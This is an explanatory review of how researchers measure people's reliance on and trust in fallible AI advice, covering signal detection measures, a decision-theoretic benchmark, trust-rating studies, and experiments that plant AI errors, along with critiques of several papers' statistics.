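A person who suspects every picture will catch all the fakes, but she will also call every genuine photograph fake. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates the skill of telling two categories apart from a general leaning towards one answer. In the picture task, a hit means calling a fake picture fake, and a false alarm means calling a real photograph fake. The theory combines the two rates as follows:

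d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone whose answers are unrelated to the pictures, and grows as she tells the pictures apart better. The bias, c, is zero for someone who favours neither answer, positive for someone reluctant to answer "fake" and negative for someone quick to answer it.

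Suppose that half the 100 pictures in the example are fake. Without advice, the person labels 35 of the 50 fakes and 15 of the 50 real photographs as fake, which gives a d′ of 1.05. With advice, she has 42 hits and nine false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.91. *Interacting with fallible AI* measures how much a participant gained from the AI as d′ with advice minus d′ without it, which is 0.86 in this example.

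This gain doesn't show whether she followed the good advice and rejected the bad, so Peters and Scharlau also calculate it separately for each kind.

| | d′ alone | d′ with advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80 pictures with right advice | 1.05 | 2.88 | +1.83 |
| The 20 pictures with wrong advice | 1.05 | −0.25 | −1.30 |

(The last row assumes that with wrong advice she has five hits and six false alarms among ten fakes and ten real photographs.) Peters and Scharlau interpret a positive difference for right advice and a negative one for wrong advice as general reliance, because a person who follows the AI does better when it is right and worse when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance would produce a positive difference for right advice and a difference near zero for wrong advice, because the wrong advice would not mislead her. On average, their participants showed the pattern of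 general reliance.

The person in the example also shows "general reliance", even though she corrected most of her errors and kept most of her right answers. The term covers a wide range, from people who follow every label to people who are quite selective but still follow some wrong ones, so the size of the negative difference matters as well as its sign.

The positive difference in d′ may also be due to practice alone, because participants had already seen the task by the time they received advice. Comparing two groups with the same practice but different instructions avoids this problem, and Peters and Scharlau wanted to make that comparison.

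Wrong advice was also fairly rare in their study, at about a fifth of trials. With so few trials, a participant's hit rate can easily be 0% or 100%, which makes z infinite. Peters and Scharlau therefore added 0.5 to every count. They also estimated d′ with a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each participant and group. The range is wider where there are fewer trials.

The same formulas work when the two categories are right and wrong advice instead of real and fake pictures, and Schoeffer and colleagues mention that researchers have studied the detection of AI errors this way. A hit then means rejecting wrong advice, and a false alarm means rejecting right advice. In the 38 disagreements, the person rejects nine of 14 wrong labels and six of 24 right ones, so her d′ is 1.04.

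Now suppose a warning makes her more suspicious, and she rejects 11 of the 14 wrong labels but also 10 of the 24 right ones. Her relative self-reliance rises from 64% to 79%, so the warning would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But her d′ is 1.00, almost the same as before. Only her bias has changed, from 0.15 to −0.29, which means she now leans towards rejecting advice. Her accuracy falls from 83% to 81% because she rejects two more wrong labels but also four more right ones.

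### Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

Raw counts cannot show how well a person could have done with the information she had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard for this, starting from a contradiction in earlier studies. In many of them, people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by always following the AI, so they seem to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who examine the errors often find that people accepted wrong advice, and conclude that they rely on it too much.

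Guo and colleagues resolve this by judging reliance over many cases instead of one at a time. They define a person's reliance level as her switch rate, the probability that she goes with the AI when it disagrees with her. They then compare it with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same picture, first answer and advice. This ideal decision-maker doesn't know the correct answer, but she knows how likely the AI and the person are to be right in each kind of case, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal one, and under-relies if it is lower.

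Suppose that in the example, 22 of the 38 disagreements concern faces, where the AI is right 20 times, and 16 concern everyday objects, where it is right only four times. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on faces and the person's first answer on objects. That gives 20 right answers on faces and 12 on objects, plus the 56 cases where both were right from the start, for a total of 88. Guo and colleagues' framework compares four scores.

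| Score | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | The better of always following the AI and always following the person | 80 |
| Rational benchmark | The ideal decision-maker | 88 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | The best possible score at the person's own reliance level | 87.5 |
| Behaviour | What the person achieved | 83 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 22 disagreements and the person's first answer in 23. Under the mis-reliant benchmark, she might instead have to follow the AI 23 times. The extra object would be one where the AI has a 25% chance of being right and the first answer has a 75% chance, so her expected number of right answers would fall by 0.5.

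Guo and colleagues then divide the lost points by the distance between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that combining the person and the AI could add:

reliance loss = (rational benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − behaviour) / (rational benchmark − rational baseline)

The reliance loss is 0.5/8, or 6%, and the discrimination loss is 4.5/8, or 56%. The person follows the AI about as often as she should, but too often on the wrong pictures. Telling her to follow it less would barely help, but telling her that it is poor at objects might help a lot.

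The framework uses payoffs, so a missed tumour can count for more than a false alarm. It also treats a bad choice as serious only when a clearly better one was available. If the person and the AI are equally likely to be right about a picture, it makes no difference whose answer she uses, but a count of over-reliance would still record an error half the time.

The main weakness is that researchers have to decide what the ideal decision-maker could have known. If nothing about the pictures had indicated when the AI was likely to be right, the ideal policy would have been to follow it in all 38 disagreements, and the person's reliance level of 61% would have counted as under-reliance instead of slight over-reliance. Real texts and pictures hardly ever repeat, so researchers cannot look up how often the AI was right in identical cases. One solution is to treat every case as unique, which in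 effect gives the ideal decision-maker hindsight. In the example, the ideal decision-maker would then score 94, missing only the six cases where both the person and the AI were wrong, and the discrimination loss would rise to 71%, though nobody could have avoided all of it. The alternative is to group similar cases and work out the best choice for each group. Guo and colleagues used hindsight for their main results and report that grouping led to the same conclusions.

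The framework is also limited to choices between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't cover numerical answers that fall between the two. Discrimination loss combines two mistakes that would need different remedies. One is misjudging the AI's chances of being right, and the other is misjudging one's own.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews with the help of an AI that was far better at it than they were. Even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from the human answers, so participants had little chance of beating the AI, however well they judged its advice. Bansal and colleagues used questions from a law school admission test, and they had suspected that participants relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed it more often than the ideal decision-maker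 would have, but this over-reliance reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, because people followed the AI on the wrong questions.

In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, and others saw it only after giving their own answer. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss. This suggests that asking for a first answer, which most of these measures require, brings people's reliance closer to the right level without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

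## Do trust ratings follow behaviour and the AI's real accuracy?

Questionnaires are much easier to run than experiments that record reliance. Researchers could use them alone if people who report more trust also follow the AI more, and if their ratings match how accurate the AI is. One condition can hold without the other. For example, some participants might completely trust an AI that is right half the time and follow all its advice, while others trust it a little and follow some. Their ratings would predict their behaviour very well, but those who trust it completely would be badly wrong about its accuracy. Conversely, doctors may judge an AI's accuracy correctly and still ignore its advice because they trust themselves more.

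### What a rating has to match

A trust score alone cannot show whether trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches the AI's accuracy. An average of 5 out of 7 is probably too high for an AI that is right 55% of the time and too low for one that is right 99% of the time, so researchers need to know how accurate the AI was on the cases participants saw. They also need a rule for matching ratings to levels of accuracy, and there is no obvious one. An average of 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 78% if researchers divide it by 5, but 72.5% if they treat 1 as zero. Researchers can avoid this conversion by asking people to estimate how often the AI is right, but people may be more or less willing to rely on the AI than their estimate warrants.

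Averages can also hide errors. If an AI is right 70% of the time, and one participant puts its accuracy at 95% and another at 45%, their average is right although both are 25 points out. One person's average can hide errors too. Suppose half the pictures are sharp and half are blurred, and the AI is right on 90% of the sharp ones and 50% of the blurred ones. A participant who gives it a 70% chance of being right on each picture has the overall figure right but is 20 points out every time. Raees and Papangelis accordingly treat trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as something people decide case by case. They add that someone might trust a system highly because it agrees with her, without having assessed its advice.

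A less demanding test, which requires no conversion rule, is to vary the AI's accuracy and see whether trust moves in the same direction. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large experiments that did this, measuring trust both by ratings and by how often people revised their predictions to match the model's. On average, trust responded both to the accuracy the researchers stated and to the accuracy people observed. However, trust can rise when the AI improves and still be far too high or too low.

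### Do trusting people rely more?

The closest thing to a meta-analysis of this question is Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, which covers automation in general. They reviewed studies that correlated trust with dependence (reliance). On average, the correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

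Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied the link in 223 dermatologists with 15 years of experience on average. They recruited them mostly through an email to members of the German professional association. Each participant judged 24 images of skin lesions by setting a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malign". They then saw a simulated AI's slider setting and could adjust their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on five randomly chosen lesions and told participants in advance that it was 80% accurate. After using the system, participants rated their trust in it in a separate questionnaire with five statements, such as "I believe in the system".

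Participants who reported more trust moved further towards the advice, but trust accounted for only 5.8% of the variance in the weight of advice. The paper gives much higher figures for the pair of rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed: 24.1% for relative AI reliance (the share of their own errors that people correct after right advice) and 21% for relative self-reliance (the share of right answers they keep against wrong advice). These figures cannot be correct. When there is one predictor, the variance it explains follows from the F value, the test statistic that the paper also reports:

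variance explained = F / (F + residual degrees of freedom)

With 222 degrees of freedom, the reported F values of 13.9 and 10.2 correspond to 5.9% and 4.4% of the variance. The printed percentages match the square roots of these shares, so they are almost certainly correlations (about .24 and −.21) misreported as shares of variance. Küper and colleagues repeat the 24.1% in their discussion, which overstates the variance explained by trust about fourfold.

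Even the corrected figures may understate the link, because each participant's rates are based on very few cases. On average, dermatologists received correct advice after about six wrong first answers and wrong advice after fewer than three correct ones. Such rates vary a lot by chance, which weakens any correlation with them.

Participants who trusted the AI more corrected more of their errors when it was right, but they also gave up more of their right answers when it was wrong. In the regressions, each extra point of trust on the five-point scale was associated with correcting about five percentage points more errors and keeping about seven percentage points fewer right answers. In signal detection terms, participants with more trust were more biased towards accepting the advice, but there is no sign that they were better at telling good advice from bad.

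In this study, the AI's advice was right on 79% of lesions and the dermatologists' first answers were right on 64%. When the two disagreed, the AI was right more than twice as often (1,384 cases against 569), so following it a little more would probably have raised the dermatologists' accuracy slightly. If the AI had been less accurate than the dermatologists, following it more would have lowered their accuracy.

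As a group, the participants hardly used the advice. They corrected 10% of the errors they could have corrected and kept 86% of the right answers that the AI contradicted, and their accuracy rose by one percentage point. By these rates, wrong advice changed their answers more often (14%) than right advice did (10%). The scoring probably explains some of this, because Küper and colleagues counted any slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong. A participant who had put a malignant lesion at 65 therefore lost a right answer by moving down five points, while one who had put it at 10 had to move up more than 50 points to gain one. The weight of advice does not depend on such cut-offs, and it was slightly higher for right advice than for wrong.

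Every participant in the study heard the same accuracy figure and saw the same number of AI errors, so differences in their trust cannot reflect differences in the AI. Participants who readily trust technology in general trusted this AI more, while those with more years in dermatology trusted it less, though their own diagnoses were no more accurate than those of less experienced participants. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) makes the general point that people do not see a system's trustworthiness directly, so they may form different impressions of the same system.

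### Which comes first

A correlation between trust and reliance does not show that trust causes reliance. The dermatologists rated their trust in the system after using it, and someone who has just followed an AI 20 times may infer that she trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses a better design, measuring trust before the reliance it is supposed to predict. Participants rated their trust after each problem, and the researchers compared that rating with whether the participant switched to the AI's answer on the next problem where they disagreed with it.

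Trust can also correlate with agreeing with the AI when the advice changes nobody's mind. When people get little feedback, they judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them, so someone who already shares the AI's views will trust it more and give more answers that match its advice. This may have happened in *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking in which trust correlated at .425 with agreeing with the AI. That correlation is moderate, and clearly higher than the dermatologists', but agreement is a poor measure of how much the advice influenced people.

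In the fact-checking results, the overall correlation between trust and agreement is positive (.425), but the printed correlations within the three groups, which saw different explanations or none, are negative (−.35, −.17 and −.35). These figures could only fit together if group membership accounted for roughly half of the variation in both trust and agreement. A misprint or a reversed scale seems more likely, so the .425 is weak evidence until someone resolves the discrepancy. One participant's comment fits the expected direction: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

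### Ratings that stay still, and behaviour that does

Sometimes behaviour follows the AI's reliability better than trust ratings do. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group used an automated aid that became more reliable during the experiment, and another used one that became less reliable. Participants came to depend more on the improving aid and less on the deteriorating one, and their performance rose and fell accordingly. Their trust ratings did not change with reliability in either group. Trust had changed in an earlier experiment, which differed mainly in that participants did not give their own answer before seeing the advice. The researchers suspect that answering first altered how people saw the advice in relation to their own performance. If so, the standard two-step task, in which people answer before and after seeing advice,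 may affect the trust ratings that researchers want to compare with behaviour.

Papenmeier's 2019 master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making*, compared people's stated trust in a classifier with their observed willingness to follow it and found that the two did not match. The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did, and good explanations could not make people trust a bad classifier. According to *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Papenmeier and three colleagues reported such discrepancies again in a 2022 article.

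Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. The researchers promised to carry out these decisions. Some participants first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

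People rated the AI advisers 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than the human ones. Yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant. A Bayesian comparison of the AI and human groups favoured no difference by about five to one.

The extra trust may have affected reliance even though donations were equal. When AI and human advisers suggested an amount, their suggestions were almost identical on average (£36.70 and £35.90), so average decisions may differ little even if one adviser is more persuasive. The AI also affirmed what people already wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and someone who trusts an adviser because it agrees with her has no reason to change her decision. Calculating a weight of advice for participants whose adviser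 named an amount would better test whether the extra trust came with extra reliance.

### Ratings against measured accuracy

The donation study cannot test calibration, because there is no correct amount to give. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) used a task with correct answers. The researchers showed the output of a real skin cancer classifier to 418 people in the UK, who were not recruited for medical expertise. Each person saw 15 cases, each with the image, a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. Participants made no diagnosis. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could compare these ratings with the classifier's accuracy on the cases each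 person had seen. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best received a bonus.

People's combined trust and trustworthiness ratings averaged 70, and their accuracy estimates averaged 72. The trust ratings did not differ significantly from the classifier's accuracy on the cases people saw, but Ventura and colleagues rightly doubt that this shows good calibration. They compared the ratings with six measures of the classifier's performance, so one of them could easily match by chance. Many people also choose a number around 70 when they are fairly satisfied and have nothing better to go on, and this habit would look like calibration whenever an AI is right about 70% of the time.

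The researchers divided the cases into five sets, and the classifier did better on some than on others. If people noticed how well it did, those who saw a better set should have given higher trust ratings. The set a person saw explained about 6% of the variance in trust ratings, but about 31% of the variance in the distance between those ratings and the performance measures. Ventura and colleagues take the larger figure as a sign that people picked up on how good the predictions were, but the distance depends on the classifier's performance as well as on the rating. If everyone gave a rating of 70 regardless of what they saw, their ratings would exactly match a classifier that was right 70% of the time and be 20 points too high for one that was right 50% of the time. The set would then explain all of the variance in distance, even though nobody had noticed how good the predictions were. Only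 the 6% figure shows that the cases affected ratings, and it doesn't show that better predictions raised them.

Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases either, which is unsurprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses. They could spot errors only by using a short lesson on the signs of skin cancer or the scores the system displayed. The researchers had told groups different things beforehand about the AI and its limits, but this made only a small and inconsistent difference.

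The three sliders measured almost the same thing, with correlations of .87 to .93 between them. The more likely reason is that someone who has to answer three similar questions 15 times gives them similar answers, but people may instead trust a prediction exactly as far as they believe it is accurate. Either way, a rating of trust in a single prediction seems to add little to an estimate of its accuracy, which is easier to score.

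*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then revised their predictions after seeing those of an AI that was better at the task. Some learned the true outcome after each revised prediction, which should help people judge how much to trust the AI. This feedback increased the weight they gave to the AI's advice but improved their predictions only modestly.

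In exploratory analyses, Ahn and colleagues found that this happened because people who received feedback more often moved past the AI's prediction and more often moved away from it. They were especially likely to move away after a case in which they had followed the AI and its prediction had turned out worse than their own first one. They treated a single bad result as evidence about the AI, though even a good forecaster of second dates will often be wrong. Seeing the outcomes gave people the information they needed for calibration, but they reacted too strongly to individual cases.

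### An objection to calibration as an aim

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that for many decisions researchers should not be asking whether trust is calibrated. They describe a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is correct. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Because she followed correct advice, her choice would count as appropriate reliance in the usual table. But whether she decided well depends on matters the AI did not address, such as whether she should have waited or turned back.

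Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small-world problem, people know their options, the possible outcomes and what they want, and they know the probabilities or could in principle discover them. In a large-world problem, some of this is unknown and will remain so. Calibration assumes a small world, because it compares trust with the AI's record of correct answers, which requires someone to know which answers are correct. The standard for a correct answer must also stay the same, but an AI may change what its user wants while they work together. Benk and Sokol also point out that handing a decision to an adviser is only one way of coping with uncertainty. People also follow rules, proceed in small steps or rely on routine, and a study that measures only whether they trusted the AI will not show whether they chose a sensible way to decide.

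The best reply builds on Guo and colleagues' framework, in which researchers compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Researchers can value safety as well as speed and ask whether the left path was the best choice given what the hiker knew, so an unlucky fall would not count against her. Hullman and colleagues go further and argue that without such a defined standard, researchers can describe what people do but cannot judge how well they did it. Benk and Sokol answer that the framework works only once somebody has settled the goals and probabilities, which they consider the hard part.

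They are right about that, but the hiker's story is a weak argument against calibration. The AI was good at comparing distances, but nobody had shown that it was good at keeping people safe in a storm. A hiker with calibrated trust would have relied on it for distances and looked elsewhere for advice about the weather. Researchers who tested her trust only against the AI's record on distances would have measured the wrong quality, but they could correct that by testing it against how well the AI keeps people safe in storms.

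The objection is stronger when nobody can say what good advice would have been, as with the donations to the malaria charity. Benk and Sokol criticise calibration as an aim for every kind of decision, but accept that it is useful for well-defined ones. Telling real pictures from generated ones is well defined, as is telling malignant lesions from benign ones when the true diagnosis is known, but deciding how to treat a frail patient with a malignant lesion often is not.

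### Looking for distrust in visual attention

Ratings and counts of reliance also don't show whether a person noticed that something was wrong. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* gives an example from Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, in which randomly generated heatmaps, presented as explanations, increased people's trust. Those who followed wrong advice may have missed the error, or they may have noticed it and followed the advice anyway. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau also want to capture a vague sense that something is wrong that people may be unable to put into words. Since distrust involves vigilance, they looked for it in visual attention.

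The study used a theory that treats attention as a fixed capacity for which the things in view compete. In each trial, two line drawings of abstract shapes appeared side by side and flickered at slightly different times, and participants said which had flickered first. The more accurately people judge the order, the higher their estimated capacity, measured in items processed per second. If they tend to see one shape flicker first, that shape is receiving more than half of their attention.

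The first experiment, with 32 students and no AI advice, tested whether shapes that are hard to classify attract more attention. When an easy and a hard shape appeared together, the hard one received 45% of the attention, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The participants had only two seconds to classify the shapes when asked, so they may have concentrated on the ones they could manage.

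In the second experiment, 51 students saw each pair of shapes with one label, "A" or "B", that applied to both. The label was right for both shapes, wrong for both, or right for only one. After judging the flicker, participants said whether the label was correct for each shape. They knew that the labels did not come from a real AI but had to imagine that they did. Many had taken part in earlier studies with mock-up AIs and would probably not have believed again that the AI was real.

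When a pair contained one rightly and one wrongly labelled shape, participants split their attention evenly between them, so wrong labels did not attract more attention. Estimated capacity was about 112 items per second when both labels were right and 106 when both were wrong. The 95% interval for the average difference was −2.1 to 14, which just includes zero, and the researchers describe the evidence for a difference as anecdotal. They had predicted that capacity would differ but not in which direction, because distrust might make people more alert or might burden them. A drop in capacity would fit the burden explanation better than the alertness one.

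People who showed a larger drop were no better at judging the labels (r = .04), as they should have been if the drop reflected useful suspicion. The Bayesian analysis favoured no relationship by more than five to one. Participants could sometimes ask to see a shape again later, which might have revealed doubt more directly, but only 12 did. They also rated their trust and distrust six times during the session, but this analysis left those ratings out, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether attention changes when people say they distrust the AI.

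## Experiments that plant AI errors for people to catch

To measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately, researchers must know which advice was wrong and have enough wrong advice to study. A real AI may make too few errors. One that is right 99% of the time makes about one error in 100 pictures, and researchers can learn almost nothing from a single case about how often people catch errors. Many researchers therefore write the advice themselves and decide how many errors it contains and where they fall.

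Writing the advice themselves also lets researchers separate the effect of the AI's errors from the difficulty of the case. Real classifiers often fail on blurred or unusual pictures, which people find hard too, so a participant's wrong answer may be due to the picture rather than the AI's label. With a mock-up AI, researchers can show all participants the same picture but give half of them a correct label and the other half an incorrect one.

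### Scattered errors and changing accuracy

The simplest design fixes the AI's accuracy and places its errors at random, as with the simulated AI that advised the dermatologists. These errors have no pattern to learn, so people can catch them only by examining each case. It helps to fix the number of errors as well as their probability, so that every participant uses an equally accurate AI. If each of 20 labels has a 20% chance of being wrong, one participant may easily see two errors and another six.

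Other experiments change the AI's accuracy during the session to see whether people adjust. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, accuracy fell and then recovered. But people also get practice and grow tired during a session, which makes the effect of the changing accuracy hard to isolate. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* compared an improving aid with a deteriorating one, which deals with this problem because practice and tiredness should affect both groups alike.

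### One error in a reliable run

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how one mistake by an otherwise accurate AI affects people's trust in it. They asked 364 online participants to imagine that they were military operators or social media moderators. Each participant saw an AI classify 14 images. After each classification, they said whether they agreed with it and then saw the right answer. In most groups, the AI made one mistake, a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was either severe or minor, and it came on the first image, on the last or at a random point. The control groups saw no mistakes. Afterwards, all participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

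Minor mistakes didn't significantly affect trust, whenever they came. Severe ones lowered trust most when they came last, to an average of 2.72, compared with 2.98 when they came first and 3.40 in the matching control group. But when Freel and colleagues left out the control groups, the evidence that timing mattered more for severe errors was inconclusive (p = .08). The drop from late, severe errors was significant only in the military setting, so they conclude that such errors do more damage there. But when they tested the difference between the two settings directly, it was not significant (p = .58), and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people.

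Participants who saw the error on the last image gave their rating straight afterwards, so they had no later AI successes to weigh against it. They also received no further advice, so the study could not test whether the error would have made them rely on the AI less. A small study described in an abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance did measure reliance. Trust ratings were lower after a late error than after an early one, but the weight people gave the advice did not differ. The researchers suspect that many participants never noticed the errors, though it would then be odd that the timing affected trust.

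A planted failure can also test whether people check on an AI when checking means giving something up. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could call home to see whether the cat had eaten, but would then miss a jungle trip. The robot failed after a run of successful feedings, and the researchers counted anyone who had not called as overtrusting it. That seems hasty, because whether skipping the call was a mistake depends on how likely the robot was to fail, not only on whether it did.

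### Errors with a pattern

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of "tissue", each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a majority of dark cells meant disease, and for the rest a majority of light cells did. A fictitious AI labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly but mislabelled all ten in which 40% of the cells had the colour that indicated disease. The researchers kept these ten out of the first ten pictures so that people would begin by trusting the AI.

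In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those without the AI misjudged an average of 0.7 of the ten critical pictures, and those with it misjudged 2.2. The second experiment, with 199 online participants, added a final round in which nobody had the AI. People who had used the AI misjudged 35% of the critical pictures while they had it and 18% after it was removed. People who never had it misjudged 6% and then 5%.

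A third experiment, with 197 people, tested whether working alone first would protect them. It did not. Participants who began alone got 7% of the critical pictures wrong, and then 37% when the AI joined them. Those who began with the AI went from 37% to 33% when it left. In this experiment 81% of participants said they had detected mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that an AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough to avoid them. (The question itself may have prompted some people to say yes.)

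The errors probably persisted because the AI's labels followed a consistent rule. The AI called a picture diseased if at least 40% of its cells had the critical colour, and healthy if 30% or fewer did. Someone who learned this rule would also call a picture with equal numbers of both colours diseased. Participants who had worked with the AI tended to do this, calling 3.7 out of five such pictures diseased on average, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. Vicente and Matute also suggest that people may have learned a new criterion. Errors scattered at random would not teach such a rule. However, the experiments had no group that saw the same number of errors at random, so they cannot show that errors with a pattern do more harm.

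### Random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people advice that carried no information. The participants, 135 students in one experiment and 423 online volunteers in another, took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, regardless of whether the participant was right.

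When the robot disagreed, students changed their answer in 58% of cases and online participants in 67%. The students' accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54%. It would have fallen to about 46% if they had switched equally often whether they were right or wrong, so they were somewhat selective. In both experiments, people who had been right at first were less likely to switch. The online participants' accuracy is harder to reconcile with this, because it fell from 65% to 41%, and switching equally often whether right or wrong would have left it at about 45%.

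Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI too much. But participants had little chance to discover that the robot was unreliable. They never learned the right answers, and they could check the robot's opinion only against their own uncertain memory. In principle, they could have noticed how often it disagreed with them. If their errors were unrelated, a person who is right 72% of the time would disagree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about four rounds out of 12. Here they disagreed in six, a difference hardly anyone would notice. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so it made sense for them to switch. The experiments show how readily people defer when they are unsure of themselves, but not whether they would overlook an error they could see.

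### Advice that is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer, and some had help from an AI. The researchers chose questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong, and in four of their five experiments they replayed its recorded answers.

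In the first two experiments, people without the AI declined 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6% and 3%. Wrong answers carried no penalty in these experiments, so participants had little reason to decline questions. Some participants in later experiments therefore earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When every question came with a reminder of this rule, people declined 41% of questions without the AI and 8% with it. Results were similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically (39% and 7%).

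The AI must have misled some people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Among participants with no money at stake, those without the AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with it answered only 9.2% correctly. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the AI was usually wrong, but participants did not know how often it was wrong. Many have probably used chatbots that answer most questions correctly, and the newer models that the researchers tried were often right on all but one of these questions. The payment rule makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Someone who is 74% confident, the average for people with both the AI and money at stake, should therefore answer, so the participants' mistake was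 being too confident rather than deciding to answer. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually right.

Studies of chatbots also plant errors in written answers. Recorded errors from a real model have an advantage over invented ones because they are as fluent and plausible as the errors people meet in everyday use. But when researchers choose questions because the model fails on them, its error rate on those questions doesn't measure how often it fails in general.

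### What a fair test needs

In an experiment on whether people catch AI errors, participants should be able to detect the errors in principle and have something at stake. The researchers should know how well people do without advice and report how often the AI was wrong. All four studies in the table report the AI's error rate, but they differ on the other three points.

| Study | AI errors | Could people detect them? | What was at stake | Performance without advice |
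|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute | 10 of 60 pictures, all of one kind (first two experiments) | Yes, by looking at the colours | Imagined diagnoses | About 93% right on the critical pictures |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Half of the advice, at random | Only from memory | Imagined deaths | 72% and 65% right |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all answers | Only by remembering the film | Nothing, or 10 cents a question | 27.5% right with no money at stake |
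| Freel and colleagues | One of 14 images, or none | Yes, from the right answer shown afterwards | Imagined security or moderation duties | Not reported |

The first condition matters most for interpreting a failure to catch an error. When people accept a wrong label for a picture that nearly everyone judges correctly on their own, as in Vicente and Matute's task, the label has clearly misled them. If the wrong answer is instead about a film they may never have seen, they may have had no way to catch the error.

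Participants' expectations also matter. Freel and colleagues told their participants that the AI might not be perfect, following a recommendation to control expectations at the start from a survey of research methods by Vereschak and colleagues (2021). The dermatologists, in contrast, had heard that their AI was 80% accurate. An error that fits a stated accuracy probably surprises people less than one that comes without warning, so a paper should report both the error rate and what participants knew about it.

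A test of whether distrust helps also needs advice worth following. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people without the AI got about 98% of the pictures right, while the AI got 83% right. In the drone task, people's first answers were better than the robot's random ones, and in the film quiz the AI had almost no relevant knowledge. Ignoring the AI was the best policy in all three, so any message that made people ignore it would look like a success. A study can measure the harm done by scepticism only if the AI is better than its users on some cases. The dermatologists' AI met this requirement because it was right more often than they were.

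### Limits of mock-up AI

Planted errors are usually far more common than errors in a system that people would use in practice. Freel and colleagues chose an accuracy of about 92% partly because typical benchmark scores in 2024 were between 80% and 90%, but benchmark scores do not measure how often a system fails in a particular job. People who see an error in one of every six cases have a reason to keep checking, but they may stop if they see only one in 500. Even with one error in six, Vicente and Matute's participants accepted more wrong labels in the second half of the task than in the first, which is consistent with declining vigilance. Laboratory studies may therefore overestimate how many rare errors people would catch at work.

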